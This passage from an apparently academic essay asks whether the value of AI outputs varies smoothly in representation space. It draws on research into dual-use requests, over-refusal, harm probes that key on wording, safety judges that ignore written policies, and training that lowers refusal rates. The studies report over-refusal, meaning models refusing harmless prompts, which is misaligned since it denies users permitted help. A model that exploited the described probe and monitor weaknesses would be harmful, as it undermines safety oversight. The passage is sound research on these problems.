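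Because both methods used the same annotations, more or better human data can't explain the difference between them. A likely explanation for the first result is that a model needs only a few directions in its representation to produce the right verdict, and behavioural training can strengthen those while thousands of other coordinates still group texts by topic and wording. If so, correct moral answers are poor evidence that value is smooth in representation space. The second result suggests that training can make value smoother than it is after pretraining and ordinary alignment, with some loss of explicit accuracy.

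## What do dual-use requests show?

The measures in the previous section give each behaviour a single evaluation, but answering a dual-use request, meaning one whose answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, may not have one. Suppose someone asks a model how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. The same answer helps if the cabinet belongs to the asker and does harm if it belongs to a colleague. This is different from disagreement among raters, because people who knew all the facts might agree completely about each case.

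### Facts that are not in the text

The value of an answer can depend on who is asking, why, and what they already have. A thief who is already inside the office gains more from the answer than one who isn't. The value also depends on the applicable policy, since the people running a locksmithing course would want the question answered, but a school might not.

Write v(x, c) for the value of answering the text x when the surrounding facts are c. The model computes its representation from x alone, so two askers who send the same text produce the same vector. The distance between the two cases is zero, and the Lipschitz condition then requires their values to be equal. If one is good and the other bad, no constant L is large enough. Only the average over the people who send the text can be smooth:

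m(x) = the sum over c of P(c | x) · v(x, c).

Suppose 1,000 people send the request. The answer brings a gain of 1 for each of 990 people, and the other 10 each use it to do harm of 50. The total is 990 − 500 = 490, so the mean is +0.49 and answering is better than refusing. If 30 of the 1,000 are harmful askers, the total is 970 − 1,500 = −530 and the mean is −0.53, although the request's text and vector are the same. In general, the mean is 1 − 51p, where p is the harmful share, and it is zero when p is about 2%.

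A measured average is therefore specific to the population of askers it was measured on. Scale Labs analysed 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a legitimate defender, so p is zero, and a model should answer many questions that it might reasonably treat with more caution if they came from the general public. A label copied from the competition to a public chatbot can be wrong even for an identical prompt.

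The average can also change sharply between close texts. If 1% of the people using one wording are harmful askers and 3% of those using a paraphrase are, the two averages differ by 1.02, however close the vectors are. The mix of askers may also depend on the model's behaviour. If a model answers one wording and refuses the other, harmful askers have a reason to switch to the one it answers, which lowers that wording's average.

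### Can the missing facts go into the representation?

One reply is that the text was too short. If it included the relevant facts, different situations would have different vectors, and each vector could have one value. This is correct in principle, and there is good evidence that people's judgements change when they learn the context.

In *CASE-Bench*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) wrote contexts for requests that look harmful, using contextual integrity, a theory on which the appropriateness of sharing information depends on the parties and the norms of the setting. They recruited enough annotators to detect differences reliably, and found that context had a large effect on human safety judgements (p < 0.0001). According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, each of the 450 requests has a safe and an unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. The added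 context gave people a clearer verdict, but the models did not always reach the same one. Seven models from 2024 or earlier matched the human majority on between 78% and 89% of the combinations, and Sun and colleagues found notable mismatches between commercial models and people in the safe contexts.

The safety of ordinary advice also depends on who receives it. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to get in shape for a big event. A sensible diet and exercise plan suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could endanger a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. The researchers asked professionals to write profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, and had a language model rate the same answers for safety from 1 to 7, with and without the profile. Without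 a profile, the answers scored about 5. For highly vulnerable clients they scored about 3, for both health and financial advice and for all three models that wrote the answers. For the least vulnerable clients the scores rose slightly. The size of these effects is uncertain because the researchers did not validate the model's ratings against a large set of human ratings.

Their second experiment bears more directly on the reply. They tested prompts that included the facts users said they would disclose and, separately, prompts that included the facts professionals considered relevant to safety. Neither addition fully closed the gap between ratings with and without the profile. The missing facts could in principle go into the input, but the facts users said they would disclose were not enough.

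Users can also lie. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 people who ask about the filing cabinet are harmful, and some people add "It's my own cabinet." If everybody adds the sentence, the vector changes but the mean value stays at −0.53. If 90% of the legitimate askers add it but only 30% of the harmful ones do, the longer text comes from 873 legitimate and 9 harmful people, and its mean value is +0.48. The shorter text comes from 97 legitimate and 21 harmful people, and its mean value is about −8.1. Added context can therefore make the right policy much clearer while making value less smooth, since these two similar texts have average values 8.6 apart.

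Models also respond to context that carries little information about the asker. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, tested eight models on real cybersecurity requests. The models complied with ambiguous requests 75.3% of the time when asked directly, and 57.8% of the time when the conversation included an earlier request that had been refused. In a smaller set of requests, a neutral dialogue about splitting up a task reduced compliance from 74.2% to 57.2%. Such a dialogue doesn't seem to make a legitimate purpose so much less likely. Adding context changes the input's vector and often the model's behaviour, but not necessarily in the same direction as human evaluation.

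### One request under several policies

The applicable policy is the easiest missing fact to supply, because a company can write it into the prompt. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, describe how it enters a verdict. A judge, here a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, first encodes the prompt x as a pair z, made up of a safety category and a level of severity. It then applies the policy s to z:

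label = μ_s(z).

A question about wine has the same representation z under every policy, but its label is "safe" under a policy that permits alcohol and "unsafe" under one that forbids it. Each policy therefore defines a separate function on the same space, and each function may be smooth. Anyone who claims smoothness has to specify the policy as well as the layer and the metric.

Alloula and colleagues tested whether 13 judges followed a changed policy. One variant classed even neutral information about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed an average of 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. Their accuracy under the ordinary policy was also about the same whether or not the prompt included that policy, which suggests that they were mostly applying a policy learned in training.

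When the researchers kept the definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still fewer than they should have. Most judges also correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Much of the error disappeared when only the names of the labels changed, so the encoding of the request can't be the whole problem. The judges' learned link between certain content and the word "unsafe" seems to have overridden the written policy.

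Training can weaken this link. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained a reward model that takes a written policy as part of its input. They kept real conversations fixed and changed the policy, for instance by adding a category that made a previously safe response unsafe. They also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of each rule. A classifier did not always flag fewer conversations under the more lenient wording, so they kept only pairs where they were statistically confident that the stricter version flagged at least 95% of the conversations the lenient one did.

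The resulting model scored 94.6% on CoSApien and 75.8% on DynaBench, two benchmarks of configurable safety. These are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged items that are unsafe and the share of unsafe items that the model flags. A model can evidently learn to label the same conversation differently under different policies. The gap between the two scores suggests that a model's success on some unfamiliar policies is weak evidence that it will succeed on others.

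### Requests that only look harmful

For some requests the missing facts hardly matter. Almost nobody would object to an answer to "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. Models sometimes refuse such requests because their wording resembles that of harmful ones, an error called over-refusal. These requests test smoothness well because they deserve the opposite verdict from the harmful requests they resemble.

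Safety training still often causes over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless prompts. The standard tests for this are XSTest, which contrasts safe prompts with unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, which provides 80,000 synthetic prompts (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, 2026). Zhang, Chen and colleagues report in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) that one defence reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama3-8B-Instruct to 5.46% but made the model refuse 75.96% of the harmless prompts in their test.

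Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of over-refusal in the representations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 100 malicious prompts, 100 ordinary harmless ones and 100 from OR-Bench, and recorded the vector of each prompt's last token at every layer. Probes trained on the malicious and ordinary prompts separated those two groups well, but they classified the OR-Bench prompts much like malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-refused and malicious prompts overlap in representation space.

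The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The probes never saw a harmless prompt with alarming words during training, so they could succeed by detecting those words. Zhang and colleagues say at one point that the two groups share features "in the probe-defined decision space". They also show the overlap in a two-dimensional plot of Llama's last layer, but those two dimensions contain only 47% of the variance, and the groups may be separate in the other dimensions.

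Other studies locate the same kind of prompt differently. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful and over-refused prompts were visibly distinct at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and overlapped more in deeper layers. Maskey and colleagues studied harmless tasks performed on sensitive text, such as translating an alarming sentence. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the over-refused prompts lay among the accepted prompts for the same task, not among harmful requests. Grouping prompts by task gave a silhouette score of 0.45, while grouping them by the model's behaviour within a task never exceeded 0.17.

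The choice of token may explain part of the difference. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compared vectors at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting tokens added after the instruction. Refused harmless requests lay closer to other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to refused harmful requests at the end of the prompt. The later vector apparently reflects what the model is about to do. Researchers who select prompts because models refuse them, and then measure a vector that encodes refusal, should expect those prompts to overlap with harmful ones, whatever the model represents about harm.

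Chen and colleagues also offer an explanation of how over-refusal can arise when every training label is correct. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each along a gradient, the direction in which the error changes fastest. For a harmless prompt that looks risky, let g be the gradient for the helpful answer, g′ the gradient for a refusal, and ḡ the combined gradient from truly harmful prompts. One step of size η on the harmful prompts changes the log-odds of refusing the harmless prompt by approximately

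η · (⟨g′, ḡ⟩ − ⟨g, ḡ⟩),

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. If the two products are 0.6 and 0.2 and η is 0.1, the log-odds of refusal rise by 0.04. Many such steps can add up. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients of harmful prompts were similar to one another and were indeed closer to g′ than to g.

Here, a model's behaviour is smoother than human evaluation. Training the model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse a similar prompt that people want answered. Chen and colleagues reduced this effect in two ways. They removed the part of each over-refused prompt's gradient that lay along the main directions of the harmful prompts' gradients, and they trained the model to separate the two groups of prompts in its last layer. Their method improved over-refusal results by up to 14% relative to the next best method, without reducing safety.

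### Is the overlap in the space or in the probe?

A probe may confuse a harmless question with a harmful one because the model represents them alike, or because the probe uses the wrong features of the representation. The confusion is evidence against smoothness only in the first case.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran controlled experiments on what probes learn. Their probes classified the last token's vector at the last layer, and reached more than 98% accuracy when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. On harmful prompts from other datasets, accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%. These test sets contained only harmful prompts, so a score near 0% means that the probe labelled nearly everything harmless, not that it had learned the distinction backwards.

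A simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases, without a language model, did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets, mostly scoring above 95%. The probes could therefore have scored well on these datasets by relying on wording alone. To test whether they did, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts to make the content harmless while keeping the structure the same. For instance, a request for instructions to make a weapon became one for instructions to make bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless.

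The researchers then paraphrased some of the rewritten prompts, keeping the harmless meaning but changing the form of the instruction. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%:

| Model | Harmless rewrite, same structure | Harmless rewrite, paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.4% | 99.8% |

These figures are for prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. Since both columns contain harmless requests, the difference shows that the probes relied heavily on the form of the instruction. They also relied on particular words and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

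This is strong evidence that these probes did not detect harm itself. It is much weaker evidence about the representation space, because a different probe might have found a better direction in the same vectors. Balani and Panda's probe separated similarly worded harmful and harmless English prompts almost perfectly, which suggests that such a direction can exist. Probes can also overstate how well the space separates harmful from harmless prompts. Maskey and colleagues' probe separated over-refused from harmful prompts almost perfectly from the first layer, but they warn that it may have detected differences between the source datasets.

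Later work made probes transfer better by changing the representation as well as the probe. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and applied a probe at the end of that instruction. They used 13 benchmarks and three models, and always tested the probe on a benchmark left out of its training data. The probability that the probe ranked a malicious prompt above a benign one rose by 3.8 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B, but by only 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already high.

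Asking the model to answer "A" or "B", with no explanation of the letters, gave gains of 3.6 points in Llama and 2.7 in Gemma. Asking it to classify as "malicious" or "benign" was hardly better. In Llama, unrelated text of similar length gave no gain. The benefit therefore came mainly from asking the model to classify rather than from telling it what to look for, though naming the real classes helped when the probe was limited to flagging 1% of benign prompts.

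In Gemma, the instruction seems to have aligned directions that had differed between datasets. With the instruction, a probe trained on all sources but one and tested on the remaining one scored 0.93, up from 0.74. The requests and their human evaluations had not changed, so at least part of the earlier failure came from how the representation was produced. But David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects true harmfulness, and the gains are modest. They cite earlier work in which such classifiers lost 8 to 16 points on unseen datasets.

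Even a probe that transferred perfectly would not solve the filing-cabinet problem, because it could not distinguish between two people who send the same text. It could separate the Python question from a harmful one because the text is enough to tell them apart.

### Graded answers

A model that can only answer or refuse has to treat the request as wholly acceptable or wholly unacceptable. A partial answer reduces how much depends on the unknown facts. Suppose the model gives general advice about the filing cabinet, such as contacting the manufacturer with proof of purchase. Each legitimate asker gains 0.6 instead of 1, and each harmful asker does harm of 2 instead of 50. The mean value per asker is then:

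| Harmful askers per 1,000 | Full answer | General answer | Refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1.00 | +0.60 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.49 | +0.57 | 0 |
| 30 | −0.53 | +0.52 | 0 |

The value of the general answer is 0.6 − 2.6p, so it is about twenty times less sensitive to the harmful share than the value of the full answer. The full answer is still better where misuse is rare, at eight or fewer harmful askers per 1,000.

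OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the problem with its predecessor o3, which developers had trained to decide between complying and refusing. It fully answered one technical request and refused another that asked for exactly the same information in slightly more suspicious words. The new method trains the model to give a full answer when that is harmless, general guidance when details could be dangerous, and otherwise a refusal with constructive alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

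r = h · s,

where h is the helpfulness of the response and s is its compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. If a full answer has h = 1 and s = 0.3, its reward is 0.3. A general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, and a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1. The safety score falls gradually with the severity of a violation, whereas the earlier training rewarded the model according to whether it had correctly refused.

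Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of their training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, an automated grader found the new version safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe responses to malicious requests were also more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale, mostly because it offered alternatives. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on dual-use requests, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this improvement can't be attributed to the training method alone.

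OpenAI evaluated its own models by having human reviewers judge responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers applied their own standards and didn't see OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse, and responses they rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. A large gain in helpfulness with a small gain in overall safety is roughly what one would expect if many refusals had been unnecessary.

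Other researchers have kept the line between answering and refusing but tried to improve the refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, adjusts a model's refusals so that they explain the decision and suggest constructive alternatives. This helps legitimate users who are refused, but a small change in a request's wording can still determine whether the model refuses.

Graded answers also have a sharp boundary, because one added detail can turn general guidance into usable instructions. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task. Models often failed to stay safe across all three versions, and their behaviour on dual-use requests changed when the requests were reworded. Responses that turned an ambiguous request into a safer task were much less likely to be unsafe, but general answers on risky topics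 were not reliably safe. The harm of 2 in the table may therefore be too low for some subjects. If a general answer allowed harm of 20 instead, its mean value with 30 harmful askers per 1,000 would be −0.02, slightly worse than refusing.

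## What do near-duplicate outputs with opposite evaluations show?

Changing one detail can make many ordinary answers bad. The advice "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine" becomes dangerous if the model drops the "not". An extra digit makes the paracetamol answer dangerous too. A script meant to delete old backups deletes the recent ones if `age > 30` is changed to `age < 30`.

Pairs like the two dose answers test smoothness more directly than dual-use requests do. The value of the filing-cabinet answer depends on facts about the asker that the text leaves out, but a pharmacist would reject the wrong dose whoever asked. The two answers in the dose pair also have different vectors, so their Lipschitz ratio is finite, and the question is how large it is.

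### Why averaging hides a small change

Suppose a response has n tokens, each with a vector of length one, and its representation is the average of those vectors. If one vector u changes to u′, the average moves by

‖u′ − u‖ / n ≤ 2/n,

because two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart. With 200 tokens, the average moves by at most 0.01. If people score one response 1 and the other 0, the Lipschitz ratio is therefore at least 100. With 1,000 tokens it is at least 500. Dropping a "not" gives the same bound, since removing one of n vectors also moves the average by at most 2/n.

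Whether a ratio of 100 is large depends on the other distances in the space. Suppose all the token vectors are at right angles to each other, which is roughly true of random vectors with thousands of coordinates. Replacing k of the 200 tokens then moves the average by √(2k)/200, which is 0.007 for one token, 0.05 for fifty and 0.1 for all 200. A paraphrase that replaces fifty words would be about seven times as far from the original as a version with the wrong dose, although people would approve the paraphrase and reject the wrong dose.

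The bound assumes that the other 199 vectors stay the same, which is true only before the first layer. After that, changing the dose can also change the vectors of all later tokens. If the dose is the 20th of 200 tokens, 181 vectors can change and the average can move by up to 1.81, which is hardly a restriction because no two averages can be more than 2 apart. If the dose is the 195th token, only six vectors can change and the limit is 0.06. The last token's vector can move by up to 2 wherever the change occurs. The derivation therefore shows that averaging can hide a changed word, but how far the vectors move in a trained model has to be measured.

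### How embedding models treat negation and opposites

Most of the measurements come from embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search or comparison. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a program that uses such a model to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. The program raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the old and new versions is below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarm for any of them. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug", and the two versions had a similarity of 0.9608.

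The Euclidean distance between vectors of length one is √(2 − 2 × cosine), so these two instructions are about 0.28 apart. If people approve one and reject the other, the Lipschitz ratio is about 3.6. The closest of the 56 rewrites had a similarity of 0.9997, which would give a ratio of about 41. The 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so some were further from the original than the reversed instruction was.

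The audited model did worst on changes of quantity and on replacing "must" with "should". In one of the two test sets, every rewrite from "must" to "should" was closer to its original than any faithful rewrite. The model performed near chance on negation. This kind of model may therefore be worse at detecting a wrong dose than a dropped "not".

*The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that embed sound recordings and descriptions in one space. A negated description was at least as close to the same description without the negation as it was to a paraphrase. In one of the two models, adding or removing a negation moved the vector only 12% as far as naming a different sound did.

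These comparisons partly reflect how people write. We usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing most of the words. In Frias's examples, a natural reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original, and a full restatement shared about 6%. In all 180 comparisons, the restatement moved the vector 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal. We would expect this result from the averaging calculation, but it doesn't show that the models fail to represent the reversal.

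To separate the two effects, Frias compared reversals and faithful rewrites that had the same number of words in common with the original. The reversal now moved the vector further in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best of nine encoder configurations placed a reversal farther away than a paraphrase 79% to 90% of the time. These percentages are rough because each condition had only ten pairs, all from one project.

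Other work finds that the information is present. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that adding "not" to a concept shifts an image-and-text model's text vector by 31% of the vector's length, in fairly similar directions for different concepts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity in common encoders, and trains encoders on contrasting examples to make them more sensitive to such differences.

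A classifier could therefore learn to detect a reversal that distance alone does not reveal. But a method that gives each text the verdict of its nearest neighbour would still give "administer" the verdict for "withhold". The internal layers of a chat model may separate such pairs better or worse than these embedding models do.

### RM-Bench

Reward models provide a test closer to human evaluation, because developers train them on people's preferences. The benchmark *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) pairs each correct response with one that contains a subtle error. Earlier benchmarks often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In most RM-Bench pairs, GPT-4o wrote both responses.

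The pairs were built differently in each domain. For chat, GPT-4o answered a factual question and then, prompted with many examples of corrupted sentences, inserted an error into the answer. Human annotators checked both versions. For code and mathematics, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem, checked them with unit tests or against the known solution, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. The safety pairs each contain a refusal and a full reply, so they are not near-duplicates. The harmful replies came from a different, uncensored model.

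One chat pair explains what Schrödinger's cat illustrates. The correct response has "superposition" where the other has "entanglement", and the rest of the sentence is identical. A reward model gave them 4.48 and 4.47. Under the usual formula, the probability that people prefer the first response is

σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

which is 50.25% here, almost a coin flip. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, more than the correct one.

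A linear head gives two distant vectors the same score if their difference is orthogonal to its weight vector, so the near-tie does not prove that the two representations are close.

To separate content from style, Liu and colleagues made three versions of each response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version gives a three-by-three table. The two responses have the same style in the three "normal" comparisons. In the three "easy" ones, the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, and in the three "hard" ones, the incorrect response is longer or more heavily formatted. Guessing would score 50% on each.

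Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The table sets two of them beside reward models that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, and Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, trained on public preference data:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
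| Nemotron-340B-Reward, 2024 | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training, 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training data, 2026 | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with AdaJudge, 2026 | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 71.1% |

The hard scores are the most striking, but they mainly measure a preference for long, formatted answers. The normal scores are better evidence about near-duplicates because both responses have the same style, although two independently sampled programs may still differ in many lines. The Skywork model averaged 95.7% on safety, where the two responses differ obviously, but only 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. This could be because small errors are hard to detect in the representation. A simpler explanation is that the reward model could not solve the problems, and so could not identify the right answer even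 when the two answers were clearly different.

The reweighting experiment made the reward model rely less on style without making it better at finding subtle errors, which shows how separate the two difficulties are. Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affected the model's results on the easy, normal and hard splits, then gave more weight to pairs expected to raise the hard score and lower the easy one. After retraining, the hard score rose by 14.2 percentage points and the easy score fell by 14.0, but the normal score fell by only 1.5.

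Reward models can score higher than the table shows. Wang and colleagues report that the models most resistant to length and formatting bias on RM-Bench have at most 8 billion parameters and were trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

Miao and colleagues also provide a partial test of the averaging argument. They trained reward models that differed only in whether they scored the last token's vector or the average of all the tokens' vectors. They expected averaging to dilute local errors, and last-token scoring to miss flaws earlier in the response. With Phi-3.5-mini, averaging did worse on mathematics (48.7% against 53.1%). With Qwen3-8B there was little difference (66.0% against 66.6%), and with Qwen3-4B averaging was slightly better. If a local error changed only one vector in hundreds, averaging should have done badly with all three. A likely explanation is that an error also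 changes the vectors of later tokens, although the researchers did not measure this.

### What happens when training forces close responses apart

An obvious remedy is to train on close pairs until the model distinguishes them. One common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻, it increases the gap

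ln π(y⁺) − ln π(y⁻),

where π is the probability that the model gives to a response. The gap can grow while both probabilities fall. If they start at 0.50 and 0.40 and end at 0.10 and 0.01, the preferred response has gone from 1.25 times as likely as the other to ten times as likely. But the probability of all other responses has risen from 0.10 to 0.89, and some of those may be much worse.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability. In their first experiments, a model reads a statement and answers in one token whether it agrees. They trained models on a single prompt at a time, with "No" preferred and "Never" dispreferred. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The effect was smaller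 in Gemma-2B, where the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44.

This can happen because "No" and "Never" have much in common. A token's score is the inner product of its word vector with the model's last vector h. Training moves h along the difference between the two word vectors, so the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors line up with this difference. Consider invented word vectors with two coordinates, the first for how negative a word is and the second for how plain it is. The difference between "No" (1, 1) and "Never" (2, 0) is (−1, 1). If h moves by exactly that amount and the word vectors stay fixed, the result is:

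| Token | Word vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | (1, 1) | 0 | 85% | 53% |
| Never | (2, 0) | −2 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 | 10% | 46% |

Training has worked as intended, since "No" is now far more likely than "Never". But "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes".

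For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred response. Then

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖².

The score is zero if the two sums are equal. Suppose H⁺ is (3, 4), so ‖H⁺‖² is 25. If H⁻ is (3, 3), the score is 21 − 25 = −4. If H⁻ is (4, −3), which is at right angles to H⁺, the score is −25. A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the theory, more displacement. The score also depends on length, so doubling (3, 3) to (6, 6) raises it to +17. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a length-normalised version.

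Tests of the score used groups of 512 preference pairs from different points in its range. In every model, the groups with higher scores showed larger falls in the probability of the preferred response, and in the lowest-scoring groups the probability rose. Two other measures of similarity, edit distance (which counts changes to the text) and the inner product of the two responses' last vectors, did not predict displacement. The danger in training therefore depends on a particular kind of closeness in the representation, which a search for texts with few differing words would not find.

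In the most serious result, training models to prefer refusals to unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, then trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models' rates fell similarly on test prompts.

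In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and the preference labels came from a reward model. People would probably have evaluated many of these refusals almost alike, so the experiment shows what can happen when training forces close representations apart, not a sharp change in human evaluation. The same could happen with the two paracetamol answers, because the CHES score depends only on the vectors and not on why one response is better. The experiment did not test factual pairs of that kind.

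Filtering prevented the harm. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. They rose more than with another common remedy, adding ordinary training on the preferred responses. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. However, filtering can also remove pairs whose difference matters. It would probably discard the paracetamol pair, and the model would then learn nothing from it about the dose.

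The theory behind the CHES score treats the vector for each piece of text as a free parameter that training can move independently. In a real network, these vectors depend on shared weights, so changing one usually changes others. The analysis also assumes very small training steps, and the score sets a group of varying coefficients to 1. The explanation of why "Yes" gains probability and the derivation of the score both depend on these simplifications. Razin and colleagues observed the falls in probability, the falls in refusal rates and the benefit of filtering in real language models, so those findings don't depend on the simplifications.

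### Are the labels right?

A sceptic could object that many benchmark pairs have wrong labels, or differ only in ways that are a matter of taste. Value might then look rough because the labels are bad. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, show that this is a real problem. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, and fitted the probability that a model agrees with an item's label:

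P(agree) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's general ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply agreement changes with ability. The probability is close to c for a very weak model and close to d for a very strong one. Stronger models agree with the label more often on a sound item but tend to agree less often on a mislabelled one. Land and Bikel fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the item if the second fit was better.

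They flagged 139 of the 1,373 items they analysed in RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the one correct response out of four. That is about 10% overall, ranging from 7% for safety to 21% for following precise instructions. In RM-Bench, they flagged 1% to 3% of the mathematics items but 32% of the hard chat items. Many of these hard chat items pair a one-sentence correct response with a detailed incorrect one. When the question asks how to make escargot, for example, a full recipe with a small flaw is more useful than a one-line summary. Some of the low scores on hard items in the table above are therefore due to flaws in the benchmark.

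A flagged item may still be correctly labelled, because strong models sometimes agree on an attractive wrong answer to an expert question, which produces the same pattern as a bad label. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to weigh several strong models' arguments about each item. By that standard, 81% of flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Reviewing every item by hand was impractical, but they checked the top of the list.

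Bad labels may also inflate some high scores. One leading reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the detected mislabels, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that the model may have been trained on benchmark data or tuned too closely to the benchmarks, but they could not examine its training data.

How much this weakens the case for sharp changes depends on the kind of error. A reversed label does not affect a Lipschitz ratio, because the ratio uses only the size of the difference in evaluation. Land and Bikel found a pair with a reversed label in the first version of RewardBench. The task was to average some whole numbers and round to the nearest integer. One program computes `(m + n) / 2`, which wrongly rounds halves down, and the other computes `(m + n + 1) / 2`, which is right. The benchmark had labelled the faulty program as better. Correcting the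 label still leaves two nearly identical programs, one right and one wrong.

Ties weaken the case more. In one RM-Bench pair, both programs use the same code to return the length of a text, and only the surrounding explanation differs. Labelling one good and the other bad creates a sharp change in value where people would see almost none. Before fitting, Land and Bikel removed 137 items where the models' most common answer was a tie or invalid, 131 of them from RM-Bench.

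Matters of taste are common in general preference data. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. If annotators differ from the majority view independently and equally often, each does so about a quarter of the time.

Estimates of how many labels in the same dataset are simply wrong depend heavily on the judge. In an audit of its test set, *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports 191 wrong labels according to one model, 118 according to at least two of three models, and 38 according to all three.

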